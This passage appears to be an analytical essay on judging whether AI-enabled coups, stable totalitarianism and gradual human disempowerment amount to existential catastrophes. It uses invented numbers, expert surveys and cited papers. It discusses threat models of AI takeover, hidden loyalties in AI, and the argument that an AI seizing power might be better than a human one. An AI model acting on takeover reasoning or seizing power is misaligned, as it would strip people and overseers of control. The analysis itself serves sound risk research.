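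Davidson and colleagues list several ways a country with far superior AI might come to dominate the others. It could stop them from developing powerful AI, invent weapons that upset the military balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did, outgrow their economies, or take control of solar energy in space. All of these would take time, and other governments would have strong reasons to resist. Davidson and colleagues think that if the coup leaders held only one state, outsiders could prevent them from making their rule permanent.

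One important exception is that the rival powers might sign a treaty promising never to interfere in one another's affairs, and AI might make that treaty permanent. The regime would then keep its share of the future without conquering anyone. But a quarter of the future would still be too small a share to count as an existential catastrophe.

The three steps are linked because the same lead in AI would help with all of them. If each had a 50 per cent chance of success, the group's chance of completing all three would be between one in eight, the figure if the steps were independent, and one in two, the figure if the lead alone decided every step.

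### A small state and the leading AI power

Whether a coup could lead to global dominance depends heavily on where it happens. The methods in *AI-Enabled Coups* might be enough in the country with the best AI, but a dictator who copied them exactly in a small country would still have no realistic way to control the rest of the world.

The table below gives invented figures for three coups that have just succeeded. It assumes that a lasting regime destroys 95 per cent of the value wherever it rules. A regime that dominates the world has a 70 per cent chance of lasting forever, and one that still has rivals has a 20 per cent chance. The table also assumes a full recovery if people defeat the regime at home or it falls later.

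| Where the coup happens | Share of the future without dominance | Chance of defeating resistance at home | Chance of then dominating the world | Expected loss | Counts at α = 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state | 1% | 80% | 1% | under 1 | No |
| Leading AI power, with rivals close behind | 25% | 80% | 30% | about 19 | No |
| Leading AI power, with rivals far behind | 25% | 95% | 90% | about 57 | Yes |

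For the last row, the calculation is 0.95 × (0.9 × 0.7 × 95 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 24). Almost all of the loss comes from the chance of world domination. None of the three coups counts at α = 90 per cent, because that would require each step to be almost certain.

The verdict in the last row also depends on how the new rulers behave. With everything else unchanged, a lasting regime has to destroy at least 83 per cent of the value for the takeover to count at α = 50 per cent. If the rulers wanted a comfortable world and destroyed only 60 per cent, the expected loss would be about 36 points, and the takeover would not count.

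Scenario B is closest to the middle row. Such a coup would be a disaster for the country's people and a serious risk factor for everyone else, but not yet an existential catastrophe. It could become one without another coup if the regime's AI pulled far enough ahead of its rivals' AI. A group that waited to seize power until its country already had such a lead would cause most of the expected loss on the first day.

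### Would a takeover by AI be worse?

The rulers' values matter so much that some people have asked whether humanity would be better off if AI seized power for itself than if people seized it. Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking it would be, in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough note published for discussion.

He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can monitor it much more closely. The AI models he knew when he wrote seemed to him kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. He admits that later systems may learn mainly from automatically scored tasks, which reward success rather than kindness. An AI trained this way might use the future for something of almost no value to humans. A chatbot's good manners are therefore weak evidence of what such a system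 would do with absolute power.

The comparison is also affected by selection, because the people and AI systems that would actually seize power may be much worse than average. Davidson illustrates this with a graph. Even if AI systems have better values than people on average, those that seize power could have worse values than the people who would. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people's values have an average score of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary) of 10, while AI systems have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. If the scores follow a bell curve and only those who score below 30 seize power, the people who do so have an average score of about 26, and the AI systems have an average of about 18.

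Davidson does not think this settles the matter. Whether an AI seizes power may depend less on its long-term goals than on whether it respects the law and accepts human control. Developers might fail to teach it that restraint but still give it decent goals. He thinks AI is less likely than a human ruler to harm people out of sadism or revenge. He also expects an AI that could take over the world to be clever enough to avoid some disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler could avoid them too by taking an AI's advice.

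Several commenters in the discussion thread *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagree. One says Davidson may be right if it is easy to give AI the right values, but if it is hard, an AI that takes over will probably have bad values as well as too much power. Another points out that AI systems in experiments have often learned goals quite different from the ones their trainers wanted. A third read the same arguments and concluded, with considerable uncertainty, that human takeover would probably be better.

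In the most relevant reply, a commenter argued that hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI with unpredictable goals might easily cause extinction. As long as people survive, even under a terrible ruler, the commenter reasoned, things may improve one day. Someone else answered that no human has ever held that much power, and that a dictator who no longer needed other people might replace nearly all of them with AI companions. The first commenter doubted this, because most of what people want beyond food and safety involves other people, even if they only want to be feared.

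Suppose that a human dictator leaves a future worth 5 on the scale used here, but that people have a 10 per cent chance of escaping to a future worth 100. The expected value is then 14.5, compared with 0 if an AI kills everyone and creates nothing of value. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the dictator is a sadist who makes the future worth −200, the expected value of the human takeover falls to about −7. Whether the human or the AI takeover is worse therefore depends on how likely the very worst rulers are, and no one has good evidence about that.

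A coup by humans can count as an existential catastrophe even if an AI takeover would be worse.

### Safeguards that still work after a coup

To prevent an AI-enabled coup, Davidson and colleagues recommend, among other measures, that developers train AI to refuse to help with one, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, record how people use it, and protect employees who report abuses. Most of these measures work best before a coup, because a successful coup leader could cancel the inspections. Safeguards can help keep a coup reversible only if the leader cannot disable them.

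One way to achieve this is to divide control of automated forces, so that if somebody seized half the machines, the other half might still stop him. Davidson and colleagues suggest that different officers should command separate groups of machines, or that large operations should need approval from several people, possibly with a court able to veto them. The armed forces could buy from several suppliers that rely on different AI developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's products would not affect the rest. People could also keep an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

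A more speculative proposal is that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. If people rebelled, only human soldiers could act against them. This would preserve the possibility that troops may refuse to shoot, which has long been a check on tyrants. The rule would not stop a leader who had given secret orders to ignore it, but he would have to break it in view of the remaining human soldiers.

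The most durable safeguard is probably powerful AI in other countries, because a coup leader would find it harder to switch off foreign data centres than to dissolve his own parliament. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, and Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing control of AI development with allies. In the table above, the expected loss is about three times larger when rivals are far behind than when they are close.

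If powerful AI is spread widely, more people could misuse or steal it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend different rules for different abilities. Most people could have access to AI that gives strategic advice. AI that can break into computers would go first to the people who defend important systems, and several public bodies would oversee AI that designs weapons. Davidson and colleagues also prefer not to combine all advanced AI development in a single national project, though they accept that doing so might reduce reckless competition and improve security. A country that followed their advice could therefore avoid one kind of takeover but become more exposed to another.

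Training AI to obey the law is difficult, partly because each side in a coup may claim that the law supports it. If AI deferred to a committee that interpreted its rules, the committee could seize power by issuing a false interpretation. The people who wrote the rules would have the same opportunity if AI tried to follow their unwritten intentions. Davidson and colleagues suggest testing AI on as many strange and controversial cases as possible, but they do not claim to have a complete answer.

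In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged that existing protections were inadequate. AI companies' rules for how their systems should behave were not designed to prevent coups. No rule required companies to tell the public how capable their internal models were. A US congressional commission had called for a national AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project, the kind of centralisation that worries Davidson and colleagues. By September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to prevent AI from concentrating power to an extreme degree, and of one public funding programme, worth $4 million.

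Davidson and colleagues also propose that government contracts for buying AI include limits that neither side could change alone. These limits could bar officials from using AI for partisan purposes and restrict domestic surveillance that is legal but used to be impractical for lack of staff. A contract would restrain a president who still had to answer to courts and voters, but it would do little against one who no longer did, unless the supplier could refuse to serve him and he had no other AI to use.

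## Judging a slow loss of freedom and influence

In scenario E, people gradually hand their decisions to AI systems, so there is no coup or other single event to judge. Each step may make sense to whoever takes it. For example, a company may let AI choose its suppliers because the AI chooses better. It is hard to say whether many such steps could add up to an existential catastrophe and, if so, at what point.

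### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that governments, markets and cultures give people a good deal of what they want. People achieve some of this deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. People rarely notice this dependence because it has existed in every society.

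Businesses sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, most of that income would stop going to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave in the same way, especially if AI had also replaced its police. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can sometimes survive a change in where the government's money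 comes from.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most ideas, a belief could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

Competition drives the whole process, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that does not, and countries face the same pressure in war and trade. Even if every AI system obeyed its owner, the economy as a whole could stop serving people.

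The usual remedy is to use one institution to correct another, but this can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. That prevents poverty, but it leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution makes it more important to keep the state responsive, at a time when that is becoming harder. They do not conclude that redistribution is a mistake.

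They argue that there is a substantial risk of this process happening, but they do not estimate its probability. They are more definite that it would be an existential catastrophe if humans could no longer command resources or influence outcomes. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, though they think people can still intervene.

### Rich but powerless

The severity of the loss would depend on whether people's disempowerment was relative or absolute, a distinction Kulveit and colleagues draw. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing. Most economic activity might go into building computers and running calculations that serve no human purpose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even food or energy because AI systems outbid them for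 land and raw materials.

Only the absolute kind of loss is clearly as bad as scenario D, the harsh world regime. The table below uses invented values for a future in which people never regain control. For each value, it shows how low the probability of escape must be for the loss to count as existential, assuming a full recovery if people escape.

| Life if people never regain control | Value of the future | Counts at α = 50% if escape is below | Counts at α = 90% if escape is below |
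|---|---|---|---|
| People struggle to meet basic needs | 5 | about 47% | about 5% |
| People are secure, but most resources are wasted | 20 | about 38% | Never counts |
| People are rich, and AI uses some resources well | 40 | about 17% | Never counts |
| People are rich, and AI uses most resources well | 60 | Never counts | Never counts |

Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. That is true if the loss is measured against the best future people could have had. The future in the last row is only 40 points worse than the one people can expect. A person who thinks self-government matters in itself would value all four futures less, as with scenario C, the comfortable world regime.

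How widely the loss spreads depends on whether anyone can opt out. If some countries limit AI to protect human influence, the others may outgrow them, and the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least say. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks AI will probably spread at different speeds and with different results because, for example, the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and the Chinese Communist Party controls its economy tightly. But tight control by a party does not give ordinary people influence, and a country that adopts AI more slowly limits the loss only if it keeps a large share of the future.

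The result of the permanence test is mixed. No dictator would be trying to stop reform, which should make recovery easier than in scenario D. But any country or company that tried to reverse the process alone would lose a lot, and getting all of them to agree might be very difficult.

### Many harms at once

A slow process can also end in a sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by an extremely capable AI. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

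Her main example is an imagined world in 2040. Fake news and surveillance have destroyed trust, cheap household devices have made cyberattacks easy, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven attack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

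Kasirzadeh presents this as a thought experiment, not a forecast. She argues that researchers have neglected the accumulative path and should take it as seriously as the decisive one. Her case is weakest on whether the damage would be permanent. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread quickly, but not that it is irreversible, since most economies recovered.

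*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explains in more detail how harms could make one another worse. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, breaks his model into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact to do much more damage, and together they will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

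These problems interact mainly by weakening society's ability to solve them. Inequality can lead to unrest and coup attempts, which leave governments less able to act. Rich people can pay to avoid many of the harms, so the people with the most power to fix them have the least reason to. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong, or to support measures such as breaking up monopolies. Power then becomes more concentrated, and the cycle continues. Each new emergency also uses up money and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.

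Bales thinks such a crisis could end in extreme power concentration or in a general loss of control like the one in scenario E. Control by even very capable AI systems could turn out badly, because they might pursue easily measured targets. For example, an AI told to raise national income might choose a highly polluting industrial policy that leaves people no better off.

Bales claims only that each part of his model is plausible enough to deserve more study. He says he has not shown that catastrophe is more likely than not, and he compares his method to NASA's planning for ways a space mission might fail. He also deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and leaves out, for instance, the possibility that AI will help computer security more than it helps hackers. His paper therefore cannot show whether AI makes society weaker overall. A conclusion that depends on three plausible claims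 can also be unlikely. If each claim had a 50 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be 12.5 per cent, which would still be alarming for an existential catastrophe.

### When does the total become existential?

Historians could date the collapse in Kasirzadeh's story to the blackout, but Scenario E has no such date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, likewise treats gradual loss of control as a process involving many AI systems, in which no single agent causes a single defining event. Such a process is hard to reconcile with Ord's definition of a catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh quotes, as "a single decisive event". Ord's idea of a point of no return reduces the conflict, because a slow process may pass such a point without anyone noticing.

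One way to find the point is to ask when the chance of escape falls below the level in the table. Suppose a world run by AI is worth 5 if nobody ever reverses the process, and the chance of escape starts at 100 per cent and falls by five percentage points a year. The expected value falls by 4.75 points a year and drops below 50 in the eleventh year, when the chance of escape reaches 45 per cent. If people compare each year only with the year before, no year counts as an existential catastrophe at α = 50 per cent, because even the last step, from a 5 per cent chance of escape to none, destroys only 49 per cent of the remaining value.

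An assessment has to measure the loss over the whole process, starting from before people came to expect it, just as it does when several autocracies become permanent one at a time. Otherwise scenario E could look harmless just because everyone expected it. This is a particular danger with a process that Kulveit and colleagues think could grow out of current trends.

Another answer is that the catastrophe occurs when people lose their last effective means of correction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that a gradual loss of influence becomes existential only once it is permanent and people have no realistic way to regain that influence. Handing decisions to AI does not meet this standard if people can still overrule the AI, replace it or change the institutions that use it.

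This answer is easier to use because people can check whether a court can still block a decision, whether an election can still change policy, and whether anyone could run a power grid without AI. But the word "realistic" is hard to apply. A parliament may keep the legal right to switch off an AI system even once switching it off would cause a famine. To decide whether that right is still an effective means of correction, one still has to estimate the escape probability, in this case how likely people are to use the right successfully.

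Some recent models suggest there may be a tipping point. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people lose skills as they rely on more capable AI. Past a critical level of AI capability, the loss becomes irreversible, because people relearn more slowly the less skill they have left. For example, if relearning increased people's remaining skill by a tenth each year, a group with half its former skill would gain five percentage points in the first year, while a group with 1 per cent would gain only a tenth of a point. The model concerns human capability, and political power might not follow the same rule.

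Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, applies a similar idea to public institutions. Sahoo argues that governments that keep responding to the latest crisis lose the experts who could prevent the next one, and that below some threshold it becomes too expensive to rebuild that expertise. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach this threshold after 15 to 20 years without safeguards and after 25 to 35 years with some common ones. Nobody has observed such a threshold in a real government.

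There may also be no sharp point. Kulveit and colleagues list finding tipping points as an open research question, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting thresholds to later work. Influence may fade gradually, as a heap of sand shrinks without any one grain making the difference. Even then, some cases would clearly fall on one side of the boundary or the other.

The escape probability gives the best definition, because it also covers processes with no tipping point. The remaining means of correction are a better practical guide, because people can protect them without knowing exactly where the threshold is. By either standard, the world does not yet seem to have passed the threshold. Many countries can still replace their governments, and AI companies still depend on staff, chips and electricity that governments can regulate. Scenario E would be an existential catastrophe if control were permanently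 lost, along with most of the future's value, but none of these papers shows that this is likely.

### Surveillance, censorship and democratic decline

Most of the harms in these papers are better classed as risk factors than as existential catastrophes. We can check this by asking how much humanity would lose if the harm occurred but nothing else went wrong. A country that censors its newspapers for 20 years and then stops has seriously wronged its people, but humanity still has nearly all of its prospects. If most of the expected loss comes from a later disaster that censorship makes more likely, censorship is a risk factor.

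Surveillance can make it easier for a small group to keep power after a coup. Censorship can hide an AI system's failures until they are hard to correct. Democratic decline can remove the courts and legislatures that would otherwise restrain an AI company or a president. Bales adds that a society exhausted by several crises would be less able to stop AI systems from seizing power or to cope with a pandemic or a nuclear war.

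Such a harm can be very important without coming near α. Suppose democratic decline raises the chance of existential catastrophe from 5 to 7 per cent, that a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, and that every other future stays equally good. The chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 95 to 93 per cent, which reduces the expected value of the future by about 2 per cent, far below a threshold of 50 per cent. But preventing this loss would be worth about as much as removing a 2 per cent chance of immediate extinction. On Bostrom's assumption that Earth has room for at least 10¹⁶ future lives, two percentage points of risk are equivalent to about 200 trillion lives.

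Risk factors can also add up to an existential catastrophe. If each one raised the risk by two percentage points, 24 of them would raise it from 5 to 53 per cent and leave an expected value of about 49.5. A risk factor therefore differs from an existential catastrophe partly in size. On Greaves's definition, a single harm that raised the risk from 5 to 60 per cent would be an existential catastrophe, because it would destroy more than half of the expected value before the final disaster happened.

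Surveillance in one country is only a risk factor, but if similar systems spread everywhere and became practically impossible to remove, they would be part of the catastrophe.

### Will institutions adapt?

Jedlička criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening, form movements and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. A forecast that leaves out such resistance will probably overstate how smoothly people would lose control.

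This is a fair criticism, but resistance does not always succeed. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Striking workers can win concessions only while employers need them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that dependence. The criticism is strong if people act early, while their work still matters, but much weaker if they wait until AI can replace them.

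A related objection is that slow harms leave people time to correct them. Suppose people have a 5 per cent chance each year of reversing the process. If that chance stays the same, their chance of succeeding within 50 years is about 92 per cent. If it shrinks by a tenth each year because people lose skills and bargaining power, their chance of ever succeeding is only about 40 per cent. In this second case, if failure leaves a future worth 5, the expected loss is about 57 points, enough to count as an existential catastrophe at α = 50 per cent.

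Extra time helps only if people use it to keep their ability to act. *The enrichment paradox* recommends regular practice without AI, like fire drills, and cites official advice that American pilots fly manually more often. In its model, people are most vulnerable in the long run when AI never fails, because they never have to practise. Sahoo proposes protected budgets for preventing disasters, and a rule that humans must deliberate over some major decisions even if this is slower. These measures take time and money, so competitors will be tempted to abandon them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

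### Could every social problem count?

If unemployment, polarisation and online fraud can all contribute to an existential catastrophe, the category might become too broad to be useful. This objection is more pressing because Kasirzadeh wants researchers to study social and existential risks together. She has a good reason, since separate groups of researchers may miss the ways in which harms combine. But researchers can study both kinds of risk together without calling them all existential.

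A harm should count as a risk factor only if someone can explain how it would lead to an existential catastrophe and roughly how much it raises the probability. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step in that explanation needs its own evidence. Evidence that AI will cause unemployment, for example, does not show that unemployment will weaken democracy, or that the damage would be permanent. By this standard, the effects of many social problems on existential risk would be too small or uncertain to change anyone's priorities, though the problems might still be urgent for other reasons.

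Estimating how much risk each harm adds also limits how many harms can qualify. If the total risk is 20 per cent and the harms act separately, at most ten of them can add two percentage points each. In a polycrisis these contributions are harder to add up, because several harms may all be necessary for the same disaster. If disinformation and inequality together add two points of risk but neither adds any alone, removing both would lower the risk by the same two points as removing either one.

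## Reaching a verdict under uncertainty

Anyone who wants a verdict on a scenario has to combine estimates of severity, reach and permanence, although nobody can measure any of them well. A rough formula shows how they fit together:

loss = share of the future controlled × fraction of value lost there × (1 − escape probability)

The event counts as an existential catastrophe if the loss exceeds the threshold α. The formula is only an illustration, and is more useful for identifying which estimate a verdict depends on than for making predictions.

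Suppose a harsh regime rules the whole Earth, but a few settlements elsewhere in the solar system remain free. The regime controls 90 per cent of the future and destroys 95 per cent of the value in that share, and people have a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 60 per cent. The takeover counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold α is 50 per cent, but not if it is 90 per cent.

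The verdict at the 90 per cent threshold is secure, because this regime would destroy only about 86 per cent of the future's value even if it could never fall. The verdict at the 50 per cent threshold changes if the escape probability is above about 42 per cent. Whether the severity is 95 or 90 per cent hardly matters, since the loss would still be about 57 per cent. An assessor with limited time should therefore focus more on how the regime might end than on exactly how bad it is.

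### Where the formula misleads

The three factors depend on one another, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose a new regime destroys 95 per cent of the value wherever it rules and has a 60 per cent chance of dominating the world. If it does, it controls the whole future and has a 95 per cent chance of lasting forever. If it does not, it controls 20 per cent of the future and has a 10 per cent chance of lasting. Its average share of the future is 68 per cent and its average chance of lasting is 61 per cent, so the formula gives a loss of about 39 per cent. This is too low because the regime is most likely to last when it controls everything. Calculating the loss in each case and then averaging the two, weighted by their probabilities, gives about 55 per cent, which is above the lower threshold.

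But a regime may become less severe as its power becomes more secure, because rulers who feel secure have less need to terrorise people. If the regime in this example destroyed only 50 per cent of the value once it dominated the world, the loss would fall from 55 to about 29 per cent.

The formula also leaves out any harm done before people escape. A thousand years of tyranny would be only 0.1 per cent of a million-year future, but 10 per cent of a 10,000-year one. Leaving out incomplete recovery probably matters more. In the case with the free settlements, if people who escaped could regain only 80 per cent of the value the regime had controlled, the loss would rise from 60 per cent to about 65 per cent.

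### Verdicts on the five scenarios

The table below applies the formula to the five scenarios, using invented figures. Scenario B has no single set of inputs because its loss is an average over several possible outcomes of a coup.

| Scenario | Reach, severity and escape probability | Loss | Verdict at α = 50% | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one surveillance state | 1%, 95%, 50% | under 1% | Serious harm | The state comes to lead the world in AI, or similar systems make most of the world's autocracies impossible to remove |
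| B: coup in a superpower | Varies with the outcome | about 19% | Serious harm at home and a risk factor elsewhere | Rivals' AI falls far behind, which raises the loss to about 57% |
| C: comfortable world regime | 100%, 40–70%, 10% | 36–63% | Existential on some moral views | A different view of whether a political voice and variety matter in themselves |
| D: harsh world regime | 100%, 95%, 26% | about 70% | Existential | The regime still needs human staff and will probably fall before it can replace them |
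| E: gradual loss of control | 100%, 40–95%, 40% | 24–57% | A risk factor while people can still correct course | People lose their last effective means of correction, along with most of the future's value |

On these figures, none of the five scenarios counts as an existential catastrophe at α = 90 per cent. Scenario A is the easiest to judge, because the state's reach is so small. The evidence needed to judge the others differs from one scenario to another. An expert on AI hardware might change the verdict on scenario B but would have no special insight into scenario C, where the main disagreement is moral.

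The verdict on scenario E could change suddenly if society suffered the kind of final shock that Kasirzadeh describes.

### How likely is stable totalitarianism?

These verdicts assume that the scenario happens, so they do not tell anyone how much to worry. 80,000 Hours made a rough estimate of the risk of stable totalitarianism over about the next century by multiplying three guesses:

- There is a 25 per cent chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes it possible for a regime to entrench itself.
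- If so, there is a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group tries.
- If someone tries, there is a 5 per cent chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The result is about 0.3 per cent. 80,000 Hours says it is unsure of all three numbers and invites readers to try their own. The answer can change a great deal:

| Change to the guesses | Technology exists | Somebody tries | They succeed | Overall risk |
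|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.3% |
| All three halved | 12.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0.04% |
| An attempt is likely | 25% | 75% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Success is easier | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.6% |
| All three much higher | 75% | 75% | 25% | 14% |

The guessed probability that anyone tries seems low if many governments would have the technology. If ten leaders each had an independent 10 per cent chance of trying, the chance that at least one did would be about 65 per cent.

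80,000 Hours put the chance of success at only 5 per cent partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. If people took the low overall risk as a reason not to act, the resistance might be weaker and the risk higher.

It is also unclear how much of the 0.3 per cent refers to existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours describes four routes to stable totalitarianism. In one, the government of a single large country buys, copies or steals the technology and oppresses its own people indefinitely, while the rest of the world remains free. 80,000 Hours accepts that this might not destroy all the value of the future. If the country held a fifth of the future's value, even a permanent regime with a severity of 95 per cent would cause a loss of only 19 per cent. The calculation behind the estimate also requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which such a government would not need. The estimate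 may therefore be too low for stable totalitarianism in general, yet still include some regimes that fail the reach test.

Caplan's estimate is higher but covers a much longer period. He gave a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 per cent per century. This looks close to the figure from 80,000 Hours, but the two estimates are for different events, and Caplan's is not specifically about AI.

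Caplan's definition requires global reach, and a totalitarian government would presumably do severe harm, but the definition does not require permanence. Lasting 1,000 years would be extraordinary, since Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen, as Caplan noted on Econlib. Yet if a regime fell after 1,000 years and humanity had millions of good years left, the catastrophe would have been recoverable.

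Caplan also explained how his 5 per cent estimate would change in different circumstances, and 80,000 Hours quotes his explanation in full. The estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease over the next 1,000 years, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. Caplan must therefore have thought the chance of a single world state was at most one in five, because a higher chance would by itself push his overall estimate above 5 per cent. Cheap and accurate screening of embryos for personality traits would change his estimate less, lowering it to 3 per cent if parents were free to choose how to use the technology and raising it to 10 per cent if governments regulated it extensively.

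These are one economist's guesses, as he admitted, but they show how strongly he thought both reach and permanence depend on whether rival states survive.

### What the surveys measure

Surveys of AI researchers usually give higher probabilities, but mostly for different events. The best-known series is by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which included a question about the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave a probability of at least 10 per cent.

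The next round, in December 2024, produced a median of 10 per cent and an average of about 18 per cent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had been 5 per cent a year earlier. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

These answers don't separate the probability of extinction from the probability of disempowerment. It is also unclear whether scenario D counts, because some respondents may have thought that the human species would still hold power under a human dictator. One version of the question covered only disasters caused by humans' inability to control AI, which seems to exclude a dictator whose AI obeys him perfectly.

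The same researchers agreed more about authoritarian misuse of AI. PYMNTS reports that 73 per cent thought it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. But a person can be extremely concerned about a brutal regime without expecting it to last.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed people about dystopia separately from the collapse of civilisation. It asked how likely it is that, within a decade or two, advanced AI will overtake the world's governments and impose a form of government that most of humanity finds unacceptable. The examples included constant surveillance, extreme poverty and a ban on religion. This question is closer to scenario D than anything in the AI Impacts surveys, but it leaves out human dictators, dystopias that most people accept, and whether the new government would last.

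In 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance responded to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability that each of five scenarios was responsible. The median for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent. One of the five was deliberate misuse of AI outside war, which includes mass murder by terrorists as well as tyranny. Someone who put the total risk from AI at 10 per cent and agreed with the median would put the risk from misuse at about 1 per cent. The respondents disagreed widely, and their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

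A more recent study addresses concentrated power but uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over three rounds, so that the experts could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm from AI-driven concentration of power by 2030 at 18 per cent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that their estimate stayed above 10 per cent even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

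In this study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, so the 18 per cent figure covers many outcomes from which humanity would recover easily. Adding it to the figures for the other risks would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap (GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026).

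In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That would be an important risk factor, because it would remove some of the rivals that now limit any one regime. But the forecast implies little about permanent loss, because democracies that fail often recover.

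None of these surveys measures the chance that AI will help create a regime that permanently destroys most of the future's value while people survive. The gap between 0.3 per cent and 18 per cent therefore exists mainly because respondents answered different questions. For the existential outcome alone, a range from about 0.1 per cent to several per cent over the next century seems defensible. Nobody knows enough to justify a single precise figure.

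### Why power concentration ranks higher

80,000 Hours lists stable totalitarianism as "sometimes recommended" for people choosing a career, and gives a newer problem, extreme power concentration, its highest priority. It does not compare the two ratings directly, but its reasons for each explain most of the difference. Those reasons do not depend on extreme power concentration being worse if it happens.

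Extreme power concentration covers more outcomes than totalitarianism, because a totalitarian regime has to subjugate a whole population, while power can become concentrated under rulers who leave most people alone. It can also happen in more ways. A group might seize power directly, become so rich that governments no longer matter, or prevent people from understanding what is going on until it is too late to organise. 80,000 Hours thinks these processes could reinforce one another, and considers some of the underlying causes, such as AI replacing human workers, fairly likely.

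The problem also looks easier to work on. Engineers can check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and governments can require companies to disclose what their systems can do, whereas most people cannot influence the wars, revolts and successions that have ended totalitarian regimes. These measures would also make it harder for AI systems to seize power for themselves, which 80,000 Hours considers the most pressing problem.

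A broader problem can deserve more attention even if fewer of its outcomes meet the definition of existential catastrophe. A 0.3 per cent chance of losing 95 points is an expected loss of about 0.3 points. If extreme power concentration had a 5 per cent chance of happening and caused an average loss of 40 points, the expected loss would be 2 points. That is about seven times as much, even though the average case would not count as an existential catastrophe at α = 50 per cent.

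### Two costly mistakes

An assessor can make two opposite mistakes, and both can contribute to a permanent loss.

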